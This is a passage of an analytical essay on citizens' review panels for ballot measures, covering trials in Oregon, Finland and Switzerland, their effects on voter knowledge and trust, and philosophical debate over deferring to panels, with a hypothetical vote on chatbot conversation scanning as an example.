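A much smaller effect could have decided the 2014 vote on food labels. Measure 92 lost by 837 votes, so it would have passed if 419 people had switched from no to yes.

If 44 percent of the 1.5 million people who voted on the measure read the statement, it had about 660,000 readers, and 419 is roughly one in 1,600 of them. If 28 percent read it, 419 is one in 1,000. No survey experiment could detect a shift that small, so researchers would report it as zero, even though it would have been enough to change the law.

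Gastil and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the review "may have been a deciding factor", while accepting that nobody can prove a statement's final effect on an election. The panel's page may have lost the measure votes, since the panel opposed it by 11 to 9, but the page also told readers that food prices had not risen in countries with labels. It may have won the measure more votes than it lost, in which case the margin would have been wider without it.

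Other influences were certainly larger. The measure's lead in the polls shrank from 54 to 16 percent in early August to 44 to 43 percent in late October, after an expensive campaign. The result was so close that any single advertisement might also have been decisive.

Small mistakes in a statement can therefore matter a good deal. The panel's misleading finding about labels on ordinary food would have changed the result if it had put off as few as about one reader in a thousand.

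## Trials in Finland and Switzerland

Most American reviews have covered measures on which the parties hardly disagreed about the facts. The first European trial, held in Finland in 2019, covered a merger that had divided a small community by language. Swiss researchers have since organised at least six more panels, including one that met for a single day and another that met online. Most people who read the panels' statements liked them, but the share of voters who read them ranged from less than a quarter to about three-quarters.

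### A divisive merger in Korsholm

Korsholm is a municipality of about 19,000 people on Finland's west coast. About 70 percent of them speak Swedish as their first language, compared with 5 percent of all Finns. In March 2019 the council held an advisory referendum on merging with the neighbouring city of Vaasa, which has 65,000 people and is mostly Finnish-speaking. Korsholm's Swedish speakers would have become a minority in the merged city.

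*Beyond polarization and selective trust* (Setälä, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey in which 6,686 residents rated the merger from 0 (entirely against) to 10 (entirely for). The average was 4.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If half had chosen 0 and half 10, the standard deviation would have been 5, so a large share must have answered near 0 or 10. Swedish speakers averaged 3.7 and Finnish speakers 7.4. Party labels did not help voters, because the leading figures on both sides belonged to the same party. The dispute led to harassment and threats.

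Researchers from two Finnish universities ran the panel, which they called a Citizens' Jury. The municipality provided only the rooms. *Deliberative Mini-publics Facilitating Voter Knowledge and Judgement* (Setälä, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team wrote to 1,400 residents, of whom 320 answered and 73 volunteered. The team chose 24 of the volunteers, balancing them by language, area, gender, age and opinion of the merger. The 21 who turned up, 14 Swedish speakers and seven Finnish speakers, each received €500. On average they slightly favoured the merger, at 5.7 on the same scale.

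The jury met over two weekends in February. The public could attend only the hearings with campaigners and experts, because the organisers feared that neighbours would pressure members. Members spoke in their own language, with interpreters when needed, and small committees checked that the Swedish and Finnish texts matched. The jury unanimously approved eight key findings and three arguments for each side, and did not publish a tally.

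As in Oregon, drafting was the hardest part. On the third day, when members were working on claims for the statement, six of the 21 felt pressure more often than "rarely" to agree with others. They mostly blamed the tight schedule. Local newspapers also raised concerns about whether Finnish speakers could take a full part in a mostly Swedish-speaking group and whether some members were too close to the campaign for the merger.

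About three weeks before the vote, the organisers posted the statement to some 15,000 voters, and the main Swedish-language newspaper printed it in full. In a survey after the referendum, 76 percent of respondents said they had read it. Of those readers, 63 percent found it helpful in deciding how to vote, 56 percent learned something new from it and 72 percent considered it trustworthy.

Only 24 percent of the people invited to take this survey answered, and readers were probably more likely to respond than non-readers. If they were twice as likely, the true readership was about 62 percent, still a clear majority.

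### A source that both camps trusted

Before releasing the statement, the researchers posted a questionnaire to two random groups of 500 residents and enclosed the statement for one group. The deadline was only a few days away and the post was slow, so the team had to discard many late replies. The remaining replies came from 97 people who had received the statement and 77 who had not.

The questionnaire asked how much people trusted various sources of information about the merger, from 0 to 10. The averages below leave out people who had not decided how to vote:

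| Source | Planned to vote yes | Planned to vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Politicians for the merger | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Citizens' Jury | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Local media | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Civil servants | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Politicians against the merger | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The jury was the only source that the two camps trusted about equally. It came third for both, and each camp gave lower scores to the two sources that the other trusted most. In a dispute like this, a panel that both sides trust moderately may be more useful than an expert body that one side trusts a great deal.

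The sample was small, so the real gap in trust in the jury could have been almost a point. That would still be much smaller than the gaps of more than three points for politicians.

People who had received the statement also trusted the other sources more, including some on the opposing side. Setälä and colleagues summarise this as an increase in trust in all public actors, but they also say that no-voters' trust in the politicians who supported the merger, the lowest score in the table, did not rise.

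### What Korsholm's readers learned

The questionnaire included ten true-or-false claims about the merger, scored from 0 to 40, with more points for confident right answers. The group with the statement scored 3.4 points higher. Setälä and colleagues also counted the answers that leaned the right way, regardless of confidence, and found a gain of about one more correct answer out of ten.

A gain of 3.4 points is about 0.6 standard deviations, more than three times the average in the pooled American study. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the statement and the questions arrived in the same envelope and people could look up the answers. Scores also tended to rise on the questions that the statement answered. With so few respondents, the true gain could be from about 0.3 to 0.9 standard deviations.

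The statement also made people feel more competent to decide, by 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 8. But in Oregon, readers of the page on Measure 73 became less sure how to vote. Korsholm's residents had been arguing about the merger for years, so the statement may have helped them organize arguments they already knew, whereas the Oregon page described problems that many voters had not considered.

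To measure understanding of the other side, the researchers asked how much time people had spent considering the values and worries of the merger's supporters and opponents, and how much sympathy they felt for people whose lives were very different from their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group given the statement scored 0.10 higher, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but the question partly measures whether people read the page, since anyone who has just read three arguments from each side has spent time on both. It does not measure whether they thought better of their opponents a week later.

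In the end, 61 percent voted against the merger and the council dropped it. Neither article reports whether the statement changed anyone's vote.

### Sion, Geneva and Bellinzona

A Swiss research project called demoscan, led by the political scientist Nenad Stojanović, held its first panel in Sion, a town of about 35,000 people, in November 2019. According to demoscan's *Citizens' panel in Sion (Valais, Switzerland), November 2019*, 20 voters spent two weekends reviewing a national initiative on affordable housing. In January 2020 the organisers mailed the panel's two-page statement to all the town's voters, about 21,000 according to Swissinfo.

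About a tenth of those invited volunteered, 205 people in all. According to Participedia, the volunteers were better educated and more interested in politics than the population, and too few were right-wing voters or over 65. The organisers used stratified random selection to reduce these imbalances.

Geneva's 2021 trial came closest to Oregon's arrangement because the canton put the panel's text in the official voting material. The panel reviewed an initiative to abolish lifetime pensions for members of the cantonal government, together with an official counterproposal. The canton invited 3,000 people, and 21 panelists met over four days in September, according to the Canton of Geneva's *Panel citoyen* (2021). The canton reports that some citizens at workshops in 2019 had called its explanatory brochure too dense and complicated, which gave it a practical reason for the trial.

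In 2023 demoscan held a panel in Bellinzona, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, on a national climate law. It was also active in the canton of Aargau, where researchers measured the effects on voters in more detail.

### A flyer in two Aargau towns

On 18 June 2023 Aargau voted on a climate protection initiative that left-wing parties had launched. Heimann, Gut and colleagues (2024, *Demoscan Aargau*) used the vote to test the review in German-speaking Switzerland. They invited 3,000 residents, of whom 669 replied, mostly to decline, and 125 volunteered. They used a computer program to draw 22 names by lot at a public event in the cantonal parliament building.

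The organisers matched the panel to the population on gender, age, education and region. For political leaning and voting frequency, they sought roughly equal numbers in each category, which gave infrequent voters more seats than proportional matching among active voters would have. One person withdrew before the start and another left after the first weekend, so 21 people served for at least part of the time. Each received 700 Swiss francs, based on what the town of Aarau pays its part-time councillors for meetings.

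On the first weekend, a cantonal official explained the initiative, two supporters debated two opponents, and the panelists questioned independent experts. On the second, the panelists wrote a flyer with eight facts and three arguments for each side, but no recommendation. About half of them thought that some members had dominated the second weekend. One disliked the flyer's plain design and said that nobody reads a Word table full of text.

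The researchers posted the flyer to all 13,610 voters in the municipalities of Aarau and Safenwil. It came in a University of Zurich envelope, separately from the official voting papers but at about the same time. Voters in Baden and Muhen, which the researchers chose for their similar size, politics and usual turnout, did not receive it.

After the vote, 510 people in the two flyer towns and 574 in the comparison towns completed a survey, about one in ten of those invited. In the flyer towns, 36 percent had heard of the project and 23.4 percent had read the flyer, some of them only superficially. Of those who read it, 90 percent found it at least fairly easy to understand, 85 percent trusted it and 72 percent found it useful. Just under half said it had told them something new.

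Only 13.7 percent of people in the flyer towns listed the flyer among the sources they used to form an opinion, while nearly two-thirds listed the official booklet. In the comparison towns, 22 people, about 4 percent of respondents, also said they had used the flyer. They may have found it online, but some were probably mistaken. The small share suggests that false claims of having used the flyer were much less common than in the American pilots.

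### Why it is hard to credit the flyer

Heimann and colleagues asked three factual questions about the initiative. About three-quarters of the flyer's readers showed some understanding of it, compared with just over half of non-readers. But people chose whether to read the flyer, so, as in Oregon's 2010 phone survey, readers may already have differed from non-readers. Someone who opens an unexpected letter from a university is probably more curious about politics than someone who throws it away.

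Comparing whole towns would avoid this problem, since residents did not choose which towns received the flyer. Unfortunately, the effect on a whole town would be hard to see. Suppose the flyer raised the share of readers with some understanding by 20 percentage points. With 23.4 percent readership, the share for the whole town would rise by

0.234 × 20 = 4.7 percentage points.

The margin of error for a comparison between samples of this size is about 6 points.

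Aargau also voted that day on a cantonal ombudsman law that had no flyer, which gave the researchers a useful way to check whether the towns were comparable. People in the flyer towns and the comparison towns knew about as much as each other about that law. This suggests that the towns were similar to begin with, but it does not show that people who read the flyer were similar to those who did not.

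Heimann and Kübler, in *Unveiling the impact of a Citizens' Initiative Review statement*, conclude that reading the panel's text increased knowledge more than the official booklet did. In the flyer towns, reading the flyer was associated with greater knowledge, while using the booklet was not. Self-selection is a problem here too, because most respondents used the booklet, making its users a fairly typical group, while the flyer's readers were a minority who had looked at something extra.

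The Aargau team also concluded that the flyer made people's knowledge of the initiative depend less on their politics. In the comparison towns, people on the right knew significantly less about the initiative than people on the left, perhaps because they had already decided to reject it. In the flyer towns there was no significant difference. Heimann and colleagues' summary describes this as an effect on readers, but the analysis compares whole towns, and fewer than a quarter of people in the flyer towns had read the flyer.

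So few people read the flyer that it could hardly have closed the gap across a whole town. Even if left and right read it equally often and the gap disappeared among readers, more than three-quarters of the town's gap would remain. People on the left seem to have been more likely to read it, which could have widened the gap. The difference between the pairs of towns may be due to chance. The American experiments, in which Democrats and Republicans gained about equally from randomly assigned statements, are better evidence that a panel can inform both sides.

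Readers of the flyer were more likely to vote for the initiative, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for political leaning. The most likely explanation is that supporters were more interested in reading about it.

Turnout did not rise either. It was 48.4 percent in Aarau and 32.7 percent in Safenwil, slightly below the average of the last ten cantonal votes in each place but within the normal range. The test could only have detected a very large effect. In Aarau, where a quarter of voters read the flyer, the flyer would have had to make readers 22 percentage points more likely to vote to move turnout by one standard deviation.

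### One day in Basel

Four days is a long commitment for volunteers, and a full panel needs many staff. Fivaz, Lombard and Schwarz therefore tested a version they called "Quick & Dirty" in Basel, on the national climate law that Bellinzona's panel also studied (*Panel citoyen*, 2024).

The organizers recruited from about 2,800 residents who had already agreed to take part in research on democracy. After two rounds of invitations and a special reminder to people on the right, 23 accepted. Two fell ill and six did not come, most of them under 30. The 15 who attended received 100 francs each and lunch. They included foreign residents, who cannot vote, but nobody who strongly opposed the law.

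The panel met on a Saturday in April 2023, from 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. Two politicians debated the law and took questions. The panelists then had just under an hour to read a large pack of documents, and worked in groups to list and rank the arguments. They voted for the three best on each side and approved a rough draft, which staff later polished and emailed for comments.

Nine of the 15 panelists thought the day had been long enough, while the others wanted more time. The panel liked the politicians' debate least, rating it 2.8 out of 5. The panelists were polite to each other but became noticeably more aggressive when questioning the politicians, and the researchers wondered whether future panels should leave politicians out. That might make the day calmer, but the panel would no longer hear each campaign challenge the other's claims. With only one day and no independent witnesses, it would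 have few other ways to test those claims.

To evaluate the letter, the researchers e-mailed it to a random half of their sample about three weeks before the vote. Of the 519 eligible voters in this half who answered the survey afterwards, 319 (62 percent) had read the letter. Just over half of these said they had read it carefully.

The people in this sample were unusually interested in politics. About 95 percent of them had voted, twice the actual turnout. More than half of the eligible voters who were sent the letter did not answer the survey, and many of them may not have opened the e-mail. The 319 known readers were 29 percent of everyone who should have received it.

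Few readers said they learned much from the letter. Among those who received it in time to use it, 24 percent said they gained information. The summary of the Basel report gives 33 percent, but that figure comes from 86 people in the other half of the sample, who first saw the letter in the survey after the vote. The law had received heavy press coverage and these readers were well informed, so a less interested public might have learned more. The researchers did not test readers' knowledge of the law.

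Readers nevertheless thought highly of the letter. At least 90 percent considered it balanced, and they trusted it more than the media or the parties, though less than the national government's official booklet. Seventy percent of respondents wanted such letters for future votes. People who had voted against the law were less positive about the letter's quality and neutrality, although most still approved. Their doubts deserve attention because the panel included no strong opponents of the law.

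The letter does not seem to have changed votes. Before the vote, 81 percent of the group with the letter and 80 percent of the group without it planned to vote yes. Afterwards, 80 and 78 percent said they had done so. The researchers included only people who had read the letter in the first group, so the comparison was no longer fully random, but opinions barely changed in either group. Only 17 percent of readers said the letter had been important to their decision.

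### Costs and online panels

Panelists' pay came to €10,500 in Korsholm, 14,700 francs in Aargau and 1,500 francs in Basel, counting everyone who attended at the full rate. This is probably a small part of the total cost, as it was in Oregon. A one-day panel also saves on rooms, meals and staff time, but it saves little on recruitment. Fivaz and colleagues estimate that a regular programme would have to send at least 2,000 invitations to find 100 volunteers for each panel.

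The Basel trial shows that 15 people can produce a readable page in a day, with editing help. Nobody checked the page sentence by sentence, the way American researchers checked the early Oregon statements. Readers can judge whether a text is clear and seems fair, but they may not notice a wrong figure. Fivaz and colleagues recommend that future panels last one and a half or two days. They also recommend a trial of at least two years on a range of subjects before Switzerland decides whether to keep the practice.

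Regular use would also take much more work. The Swiss vote up to four times a year, often on several questions at once. If every measure needed up to two days, one panel would need several weekends to cover a whole ballot, so Fivaz and colleagues suggest dividing the measures between at least two panels.

Panels can also be larger and meet online. Researchers at the University of Bern have built Demokratiefabrik ("democracy factory"), a platform on which several hundred people can work on a text together. In 2021 residents of Köniz used it to write the questionnaire for a website that matches voters with candidates in local elections. In 2023 the researchers held an online panel on the national climate law, so three quite different kinds of panel studied the law that season. Fivaz and colleagues planned to compare the three approaches.

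An online panel can be larger than one that meets in person, which reduces sampling error. A random sample of 400 people has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for a sample of 24. But volunteers are no more typical of the electorate when there are more of them, and the members of a large panel cannot all talk to each other, as 20 people in a room can.

### Why readership varied so much

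| Trial | Sent to | How it arrived | Said they had read it | Survey response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korsholm, 2019 | About 15,000 voters | Post, and full text in a local newspaper | 76% | 24% |
| Basel, 2023 | 1,097 voters in a research sample | E-mail | 62% | 47% |
| Aargau, 2023 | 13,610 voters in two towns | Separate letter from a university | 23% | About 10% |

In Oregon in 2014 the figure was 44 percent, with the statement in the official pamphlet.

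The stakes were much higher in Korsholm than in Aargau, because the merger could have affected people's language rights, their local services and, for municipal employees, their jobs. Turnout was 76 percent in Korsholm and 41 percent for Aargau's climate initiative. Aargau's voters also voted on the ombudsman law and three national measures the same day. One of the national measures was a climate law, which some voters may have confused with the cantonal initiative.

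Low turnout also explains part of the gap. The Aargau researchers weighted their survey to represent everyone entitled to vote, including the majority who did not, while Oregon's figure covers only people who had already voted. If every reader in Aarau voted, readers made up about 52 percent of voters (25.1 ÷ 48.4). Some readers surely did not vote, so the true figure must be lower, but it may not be far from Oregon's.

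Korsholm was also a small community, where the media covered the jury about 30 times and four members read the statement aloud at a press conference. The Aargau flyer went to slightly fewer people, so the number of voters cannot fully explain the difference. But Aargau's panelists came from all over the canton, and few people in Aarau or Safenwil would have known any of them. The organisers also kept publicity low, because news coverage could have reached the comparison towns and spoiled the study. With normal publicity, more people would probably have read the flyer.

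How a statement is delivered also matters, though no trial has compared delivery methods within the same vote. A separate envelope from a university is easy to mistake for a survey or an advertisement. E-mail is cheaper but easy to overlook. In Basel, 47 percent of those who had not read the letter said they had missed the e-mail or never received it.

A high share of the Basel sample read the letter, but this result is the least useful guide to an ordinary vote, because everyone in the sample had signed up for research on democracy and the researchers had asked them to read it.

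## Whether voters should rely on a panel for facts and for values

The panels in Korsholm and Aargau gave voters reasons on each side without a verdict, while Oregon's statewide panels usually also printed their vote. The difference matters because political theorists mostly accept that voters may learn from a panel but disagree sharply about whether voters should follow one.

### The case for reliance

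Nobody has time to study every public question that affects them. In 2012 the political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed that citizens could trust minipublics on some issues and save their attention for others. Warren and Gastil (2015) developed the idea into a theory of political trust in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship* and applied it to Oregon's review.

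They define trust as a judgement that another person has one's interests in view and is competent to handle the matter in question. The trust is warranted if both parts of that judgement are sound. Trusting someone in this sense frees people to monitor other matters.

Institutions often help people decide whom to trust, for example by licensing doctors and requiring judges to avoid conflicts of interest. Warren and Gastil find almost no comparable help for voters who want a reliable digest of a contested political question. Legislators, campaigners and interest groups know the most, but they are prone to motivated reasoning, which means seeking and interpreting information to support a conclusion they already favour. People who aren't committed to a side usually know little. A minipublic is meant to fill this gap by choosing its members by lottery, which keeps out most people who are committed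 to a side, and informing them through several days of hearings.

Voters can use a panel as an information proxy, taking facts and arguments from it to make their own decision, or as a decision proxy, adopting its conclusion. Warren and Gastil defend information proxies in general, but decision proxies only under some conditions, especially when a panel reaches a consensus or a very large majority.

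Their best example of a decision proxy is a group of 160 citizens convened by the government of British Columbia, Canada, in 2004 to review the province's voting system. Over ten months the citizens studied, held public hearings and deliberated, and more than 90 percent of them backed a complicated new system, the single transferable vote. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7 percent of voters supported it, just short of the required 60 percent.

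Most of those voters knew little about the proposed system. Survey research by Fred Cutler and colleagues, which Warren and Gastil cite, found that about three-fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like them who had the public interest in mind. A more educated group also considered whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. When the province voted again in 2009, the public had largely forgotten the assembly, and support fell to 39 percent.

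This is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. People who already wanted reform may have been more eager to learn about the assembly, and much else can change in four years. A high yes vote also does not show that the trust was warranted, because voters might have trusted a badly run assembly just as readily.

### Whether the conditions hold in a review

There is a good case that the panels are competent. Panelists spend days on a single measure, and nearly all the sentences in their early statements were accurate. But how well informed they can be depends on their witnesses. Oregon's 2014 panels mostly went without neutral witnesses, so they had less help judging the campaigns' claims.

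Panelists have no campaign to win, but they may still have a stake in the result because they may pay the tax or need the medicine. The lottery decides only who is invited, and the few who accept may care more about politics than everyone else. Warren and Gastil expect paying panelists to attract people with no strong feelings about the measure. That is plausible, but researchers could not check whether it happened in 2010 because they did not ask panelists for their opinions at the start.

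Voters also need reason to believe that a panel is competent and impartial. Many Oregonians first learn of the review from the pamphlet, where a short paragraph about how organisers chose the panel gives them little reason to trust it. Ballange (2024) argues that supporters of minipublics have underestimated this problem and risk a backlash. On this view, people should trust a panel only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and its members can reasonably justify the outcome to those who did not take part.

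### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks the argument for following a panel undermines itself. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory* (Lafont, 2017) describes minipublics as combining a mirror with a filter. The random sample is the mirror because it reflects the public's views, and the study and discussion are the filter because they improve those views.

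Lafont objects that deliberation makes a panel less representative of the public. Panelists may arrive with views that match the public's, but those views change as they deliberate, sometimes drastically, while everyone else's stay the same. She argues that a panel whose conclusions differ from the public's cannot claim to speak for the actual people, and she calls such a claim "usurpation".

Defenders can reply that a panel shows what other voters would have thought if they had taken part. Lafont answers that individual voters cannot assume they would have agreed with the majority, because the panel's minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty relief cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a representative panel includes people who lean toward each of them. Voters can read the panel's reasons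 to find out which side they agree with, but then they are relying on their own judgment instead of the panel's.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference "blind" in the political sense when voters have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make themselves with the relevant information. People who know nothing about a technical question can sensibly follow a group that shares their values without deferring blindly. But people with a good reason for choosing an adviser still defer blindly if the reason is only that the adviser is likely to be right and has nothing to do with their own values.

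She also worries about the effect on opponents. A recommendation that would have won 65 percent of the vote might win 80 percent because people with no view of their own follow the panel. Its opponents would then face a misleading display of public support.

### How often a voter would side with the majority

Lafont argues that citizens have no more reason to expect to agree with a panel's majority than with its minority. This seems wrong for voters who have no idea which side they would take. If a panel is a fair sample, its vote is evidence of what people tend to conclude after studying the measure, so a typical voter who studied it would be more likely to side with the majority.

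If *m* of a panel's *n* members are in the majority, the chance that a typical voter would join them after the same study is roughly (*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), by a standard formula. The formula treats the panelists as independent random draws and assumes that, before the panel voted, every level of informed support was equally likely.

| Oregon panel | Vote | Chance that a typical voter would agree |
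|---|---|---|
| Sentencing, 2010 | 21–3 | 85% |
| School funding, 2012 | 19–5 | 77% |
| Open primaries, 2014 | 14–5 | 71% |
| Food labels, 2014 | 11–9 | 55% |
| Medical marijuana, 2010 | 13–11 | 54% |

Lafont comes close to accepting this reasoning elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Goodin described to her a citizen who defers to majority rule because, under certain conditions, it gives people their way most often. She agrees that this deference would not be blind. A lopsided panel vote gives an uncommitted voter the same kind of reason to defer to the panel.

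The table also shows that on close votes, following the panel is hardly better than tossing a coin. Panelists influence each other, so even the higher figures are probably too high. The formula doesn't help voters who know they have unusual priorities, because they would need to know what panelists with similar priorities decided. For example, Warren and Gastil mention that conservatives on the 2010 sentencing panel opposed a measure that the Republican Party favoured. A conservative voter might have learned more from that than from the total vote of 21 to 3, even though only a handful of panelists were conservatives.

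Lafont's example of the inflated majority would take a great deal of deference. Suppose a share *d* of voters follow the panel without a view of their own, and would otherwise have stayed away or split like everyone else. For support to rise from 65 to 80 percent,

0.65 × (1 − *d*) + *d* = 0.80,

so *d* is about 43 percent, close to the share of Oregon voters who said in 2014 that they had read a statement at all. Deference on a much smaller scale could still decide a close vote.

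How strongly Lafont's point about changed views counts against a review depends on why the views changed. If panelists changed their minds because of facts and arguments that fit on a page, readers can change theirs for the same reasons. In the sentencing experiment, the page cut support from about two-thirds to 40 percent, roughly half of the way to the panel's 12.5 percent. Some of the remaining gap may have come from talking to opponents for a week, which no page can reproduce. Some of the readers' shift may also have been deference to the panel, since the page included its vote tally.

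### Reasons and recommendations

Lafont accepts the use of panels to inform voters. She writes that minipublics could improve decisions on ballot initiatives, especially if they gave citizens the key information and the most important reasons for and against. Setälä and colleagues make a similar distinction, citing Gastil's view that the review should be a voting aid and not a voting cue. The remaining dispute is about voters who follow the panel's verdict without reading its reasons.

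Many voters want a panel's verdict as well as its factual findings. Warren and Gastil report 2014 surveys of more than 1,000 people in Colorado and more than 700 in Phoenix. Clear majorities preferred a statement with all three of Oregon's elements: factual findings, arguments on both sides and a tally of the panelists' votes.

Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, think recommendations matter more than reasons in practice, because most people outside a minipublic learn at best that it met and which way it leaned. They therefore propose "semi-blind deference", in which the right response depends on the type of issue, how firm the voter's own opinion is, whether the panel agrees with it, and how united the panel was. If a panel splits 70 to 30 in favor of a voter's half-formed opinion, the voter may accept the result without looking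 further. Voters who are torn, or whom the panel contradicts, should look at its arguments or find another source. Voters should also look more closely when the majority is only 52 percent.

Their advice on close votes is sensible, but they trust a panel too readily when it agrees with the voter. They compare such a panel to an independent scientist who repeats an experiment and gets the same result. A panel is less independent than that, because it hears from the same campaigns as the voter, and one misleading claim can persuade both. People who check only the verdicts they dislike will also tend to keep mistaken beliefs that suit them. In Oregon, voters can easily read the panel's reasons, which appear in the same booklet as its tally.

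### What endorsements do to opinion and trust

Experiments can separate the effect of a verdict from the effect of the reasons behind it. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports five studies of this kind. A consensus conference is a type of minipublic in which citizens question experts and then discuss a policy. The researchers told participants how such a conference had changed the opinions of a sample of citizens, but gave them no new information about the merits of the policies. Participants' opinions shifted on several of the policies. The researchers conclude that simply announcing the results is an economical way to spread a conference's benefits to a whole electorate.

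The studies show that a panel's verdict can sway people without any supporting argument. Whether that is a benefit depends on the quality of the panel, which people who hear only the verdict cannot judge, so a slanted panel might have swayed them just as much.

Reporting how opinions changed is still better than reporting only the final vote, as Oregon's tallies do. If a panel starts and finishes at 16 to 8, the result may simply reflect an unusual group of members. A move from 8–16 to 16–8 at least shows that something during the week changed members' minds.

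Evidence is mixed on whether voters see panels as legitimate. In an online survey of at least 1,064 Oregon voters in 2014, 48 percent rated the quality of the review's judgements good or very good. Criminal juries also got 48 percent, while the state legislature got 36 percent and Congress 19 percent. Only 13 percent rated the review's judgements poor or very poor, and about four in ten chose neither end of the scale.

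*Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics* (Mar and Gastil, 2021) used survey experiments to study the review's legitimacy in three American states. Voters elsewhere were less favourable than those in Oregon: according to The Living Library's summary, respondents were on average uncertain or leaned towards distrust. This is compatible with the Oregon ratings, because a panel can be rated above Congress and still leave much of the public unconvinced. But readers can learn from a statement without much trust, since even people with little faith in deliberation gained some knowledge in the pooled American experiments.

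People also care about which citizens are on a panel. Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, who found that respondents were more likely to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as like themselves, even after controlling for whether respondents liked the outcome. Respondents wanted enough members who shared the trait most relevant to the issue, but also members from the opposing camp. "Ordinary citizens" may therefore be too vague a qualification. On a rule about how chatbots treat people in a mental health crisis, for example, voters might reasonably want to know whether anyone on the panel had been through one.

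### Why facts and values differ

Voters have much more reason to trust a panel on facts than on values. People who disagree about a tax can still all want to know how much it would raise. A panelist with different politics can therefore be a good source for the figure, and anyone who doubts it can check it. But a panelist's view of whether the money is worth the burden depends on priorities that other voters may not share. On that question, a group whose values voters know may be a better guide than a representative panel.

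The research on learning covers only facts. Gastil and colleagues scored answers as true or false, which can't be done for a question like how much privacy people should give up for safety. Oregon's first panels were also weakest at examining the values behind a measure. Yet a panel's statement can affect readers' values as well as their beliefs. The statement on Measure 73 changed how readers traded off competing values. Even a page containing only accurate facts makes some concerns more prominent than others.

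Many AI norms turn on such trade-offs. Suppose the public votes on whether an AI company should scan private conversations and report users who seem to be planning violence. Suppose also that 100 of every 10 million conversations contain a real plan, and that the company's software catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 of the others. (The figures are invented.) The software would flag

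- 100 × 0.9 = 90 conversations with a real plan
- 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 conversations without one

Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Voters who had heard only that the software "catches 90 percent" would probably have expected a much higher share.

A panel could find out whether the company's error rates came from realistic tests, who would read the flagged conversations, and what happens to someone after a false report. Besides the conflict between privacy and safety, it might find a safety reason to oppose scanning. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in the chatbot, scanning could remove a chance to calm them down. The panel could then set out the best reasons for each vote. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of Lafont's book of the same name, describes ways minipublics can help the wider public, including by drawing attention to value trade-offs.

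The panel could not establish whether catching 90 people justifies exposing 10,000 others. Two voters could understand and accept every figure and still disagree, so hearing more witnesses would not settle the question.

This doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Lafont believes that people can justify moral claims to one another, and a panel may find excellent reasons for its view. But other voters have to weigh those reasons themselves before they can adopt the conclusion as their own. In her example, a majority might approve of editing the genes of human embryos because it considers the practice harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh serious risks. Someone who accepts the verdict without knowing the reasons cannot tell what else follows from it.

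The same problem would arise with scanning. A panel might support it because false alarms seemed rare, or because its members thought safety should nearly always come first. If the software later proved less accurate, the first reason would no longer hold, but the second might. Companies revise their AI norms often, so voters and developers need to know which reason the decision was based on.

Revel and Pénigaud advise treating AI-generated summaries of public opinion as compasses that suggest a direction rather than fixed markers that prescribe a route. Voters would do well to treat a panel's tally on a question of values the same way.

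British Columbia's assembly suggests a more useful format. Its members first ranked the values that a voting system should serve, such as proportionality and fairness, and then chose the system that suited their ranking. A review could leave the ranking to voters. The review's page might explain that people who care most about preventing rare attacks have a strong reason to vote yes, while those who care most about confidential conversation have a strong reason to vote no. Voters could use this advice without deferring to the panel's priorities, although panelists might still match values to votes wrongly. Researchers would need to test whether voters understand the advice and apply it correctly.

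### How organisers can steer a panel

Organisers can influence a panel without telling anyone what to think, most powerfully by choosing the question. In Oregon, petitioners write the initiative and the commission only decides which measures to review, so the organisers have little control over the question. An AI developer that convened a panel on its own product could have much more control. It might ask how a chatbot should warn users before reporting them, and so avoid asking whether the chatbot should report them at all.

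Deliberative polls have a similar weakness, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, because participants debate a fixed set of options. Critics of the developer should help write the question, and panelists should be free to tell voters when the ballot leaves out a better option.

Organisers also influence what panelists hear. Oregon's 2010 panelists picked their own witnesses, but from a list compiled by staff. The commission names both of a measure's official opponents. An organiser could weaken one side by inviting a dull or badly prepared expert, even if everything the panel heard was true. Letting each campaign choose its own advocates and propose neutral experts would reduce this risk. Letting panelists call witnesses who are not on the list and publishing the names of rejected witnesses would also reduce it.

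Moderators can also influence a panel in less obvious ways, such as by deciding when to end a discussion or which version of a sentence to put to a vote. Anonymous daily questionnaires can reveal some of this influence, as they did when members of Oregon's school-funding panel reported pressure to agree.

The choice of members can also skew the result, even when the panel matches the population on age and party. *What Would Dahl Say* notes that some theorists want panels to represent different ways of framing an issue as well as different groups of people. Adults whose children have left school, for instance, may see education policy differently from current parents. A panel on scanning that is balanced by age and party might still contain nobody who puts privacy first. Organisers could ask volunteers about their priorities before the draw and balance the panel on the answers, as Korsholm's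 organisers did with opinions of the merger.

Governments often have a nonprofit or an independent secretariat run a minipublic, presumably to keep politicians from interfering. This protects a panel less if the nonprofit depends on the same government for its next contract. British Columbia went further by excluding politicians and party professionals from membership, letting the public observe, and putting the assembly's materials online as it worked.

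However, complete openness can expose jurors to pressure. Ballange would have the public follow the deliberations throughout, but Korsholm's organisers closed the jury's working sessions to protect its members. Organisers of a heated vote could broadcast the hearings and publish transcripts of the private discussions, with names removed, before voting begins.

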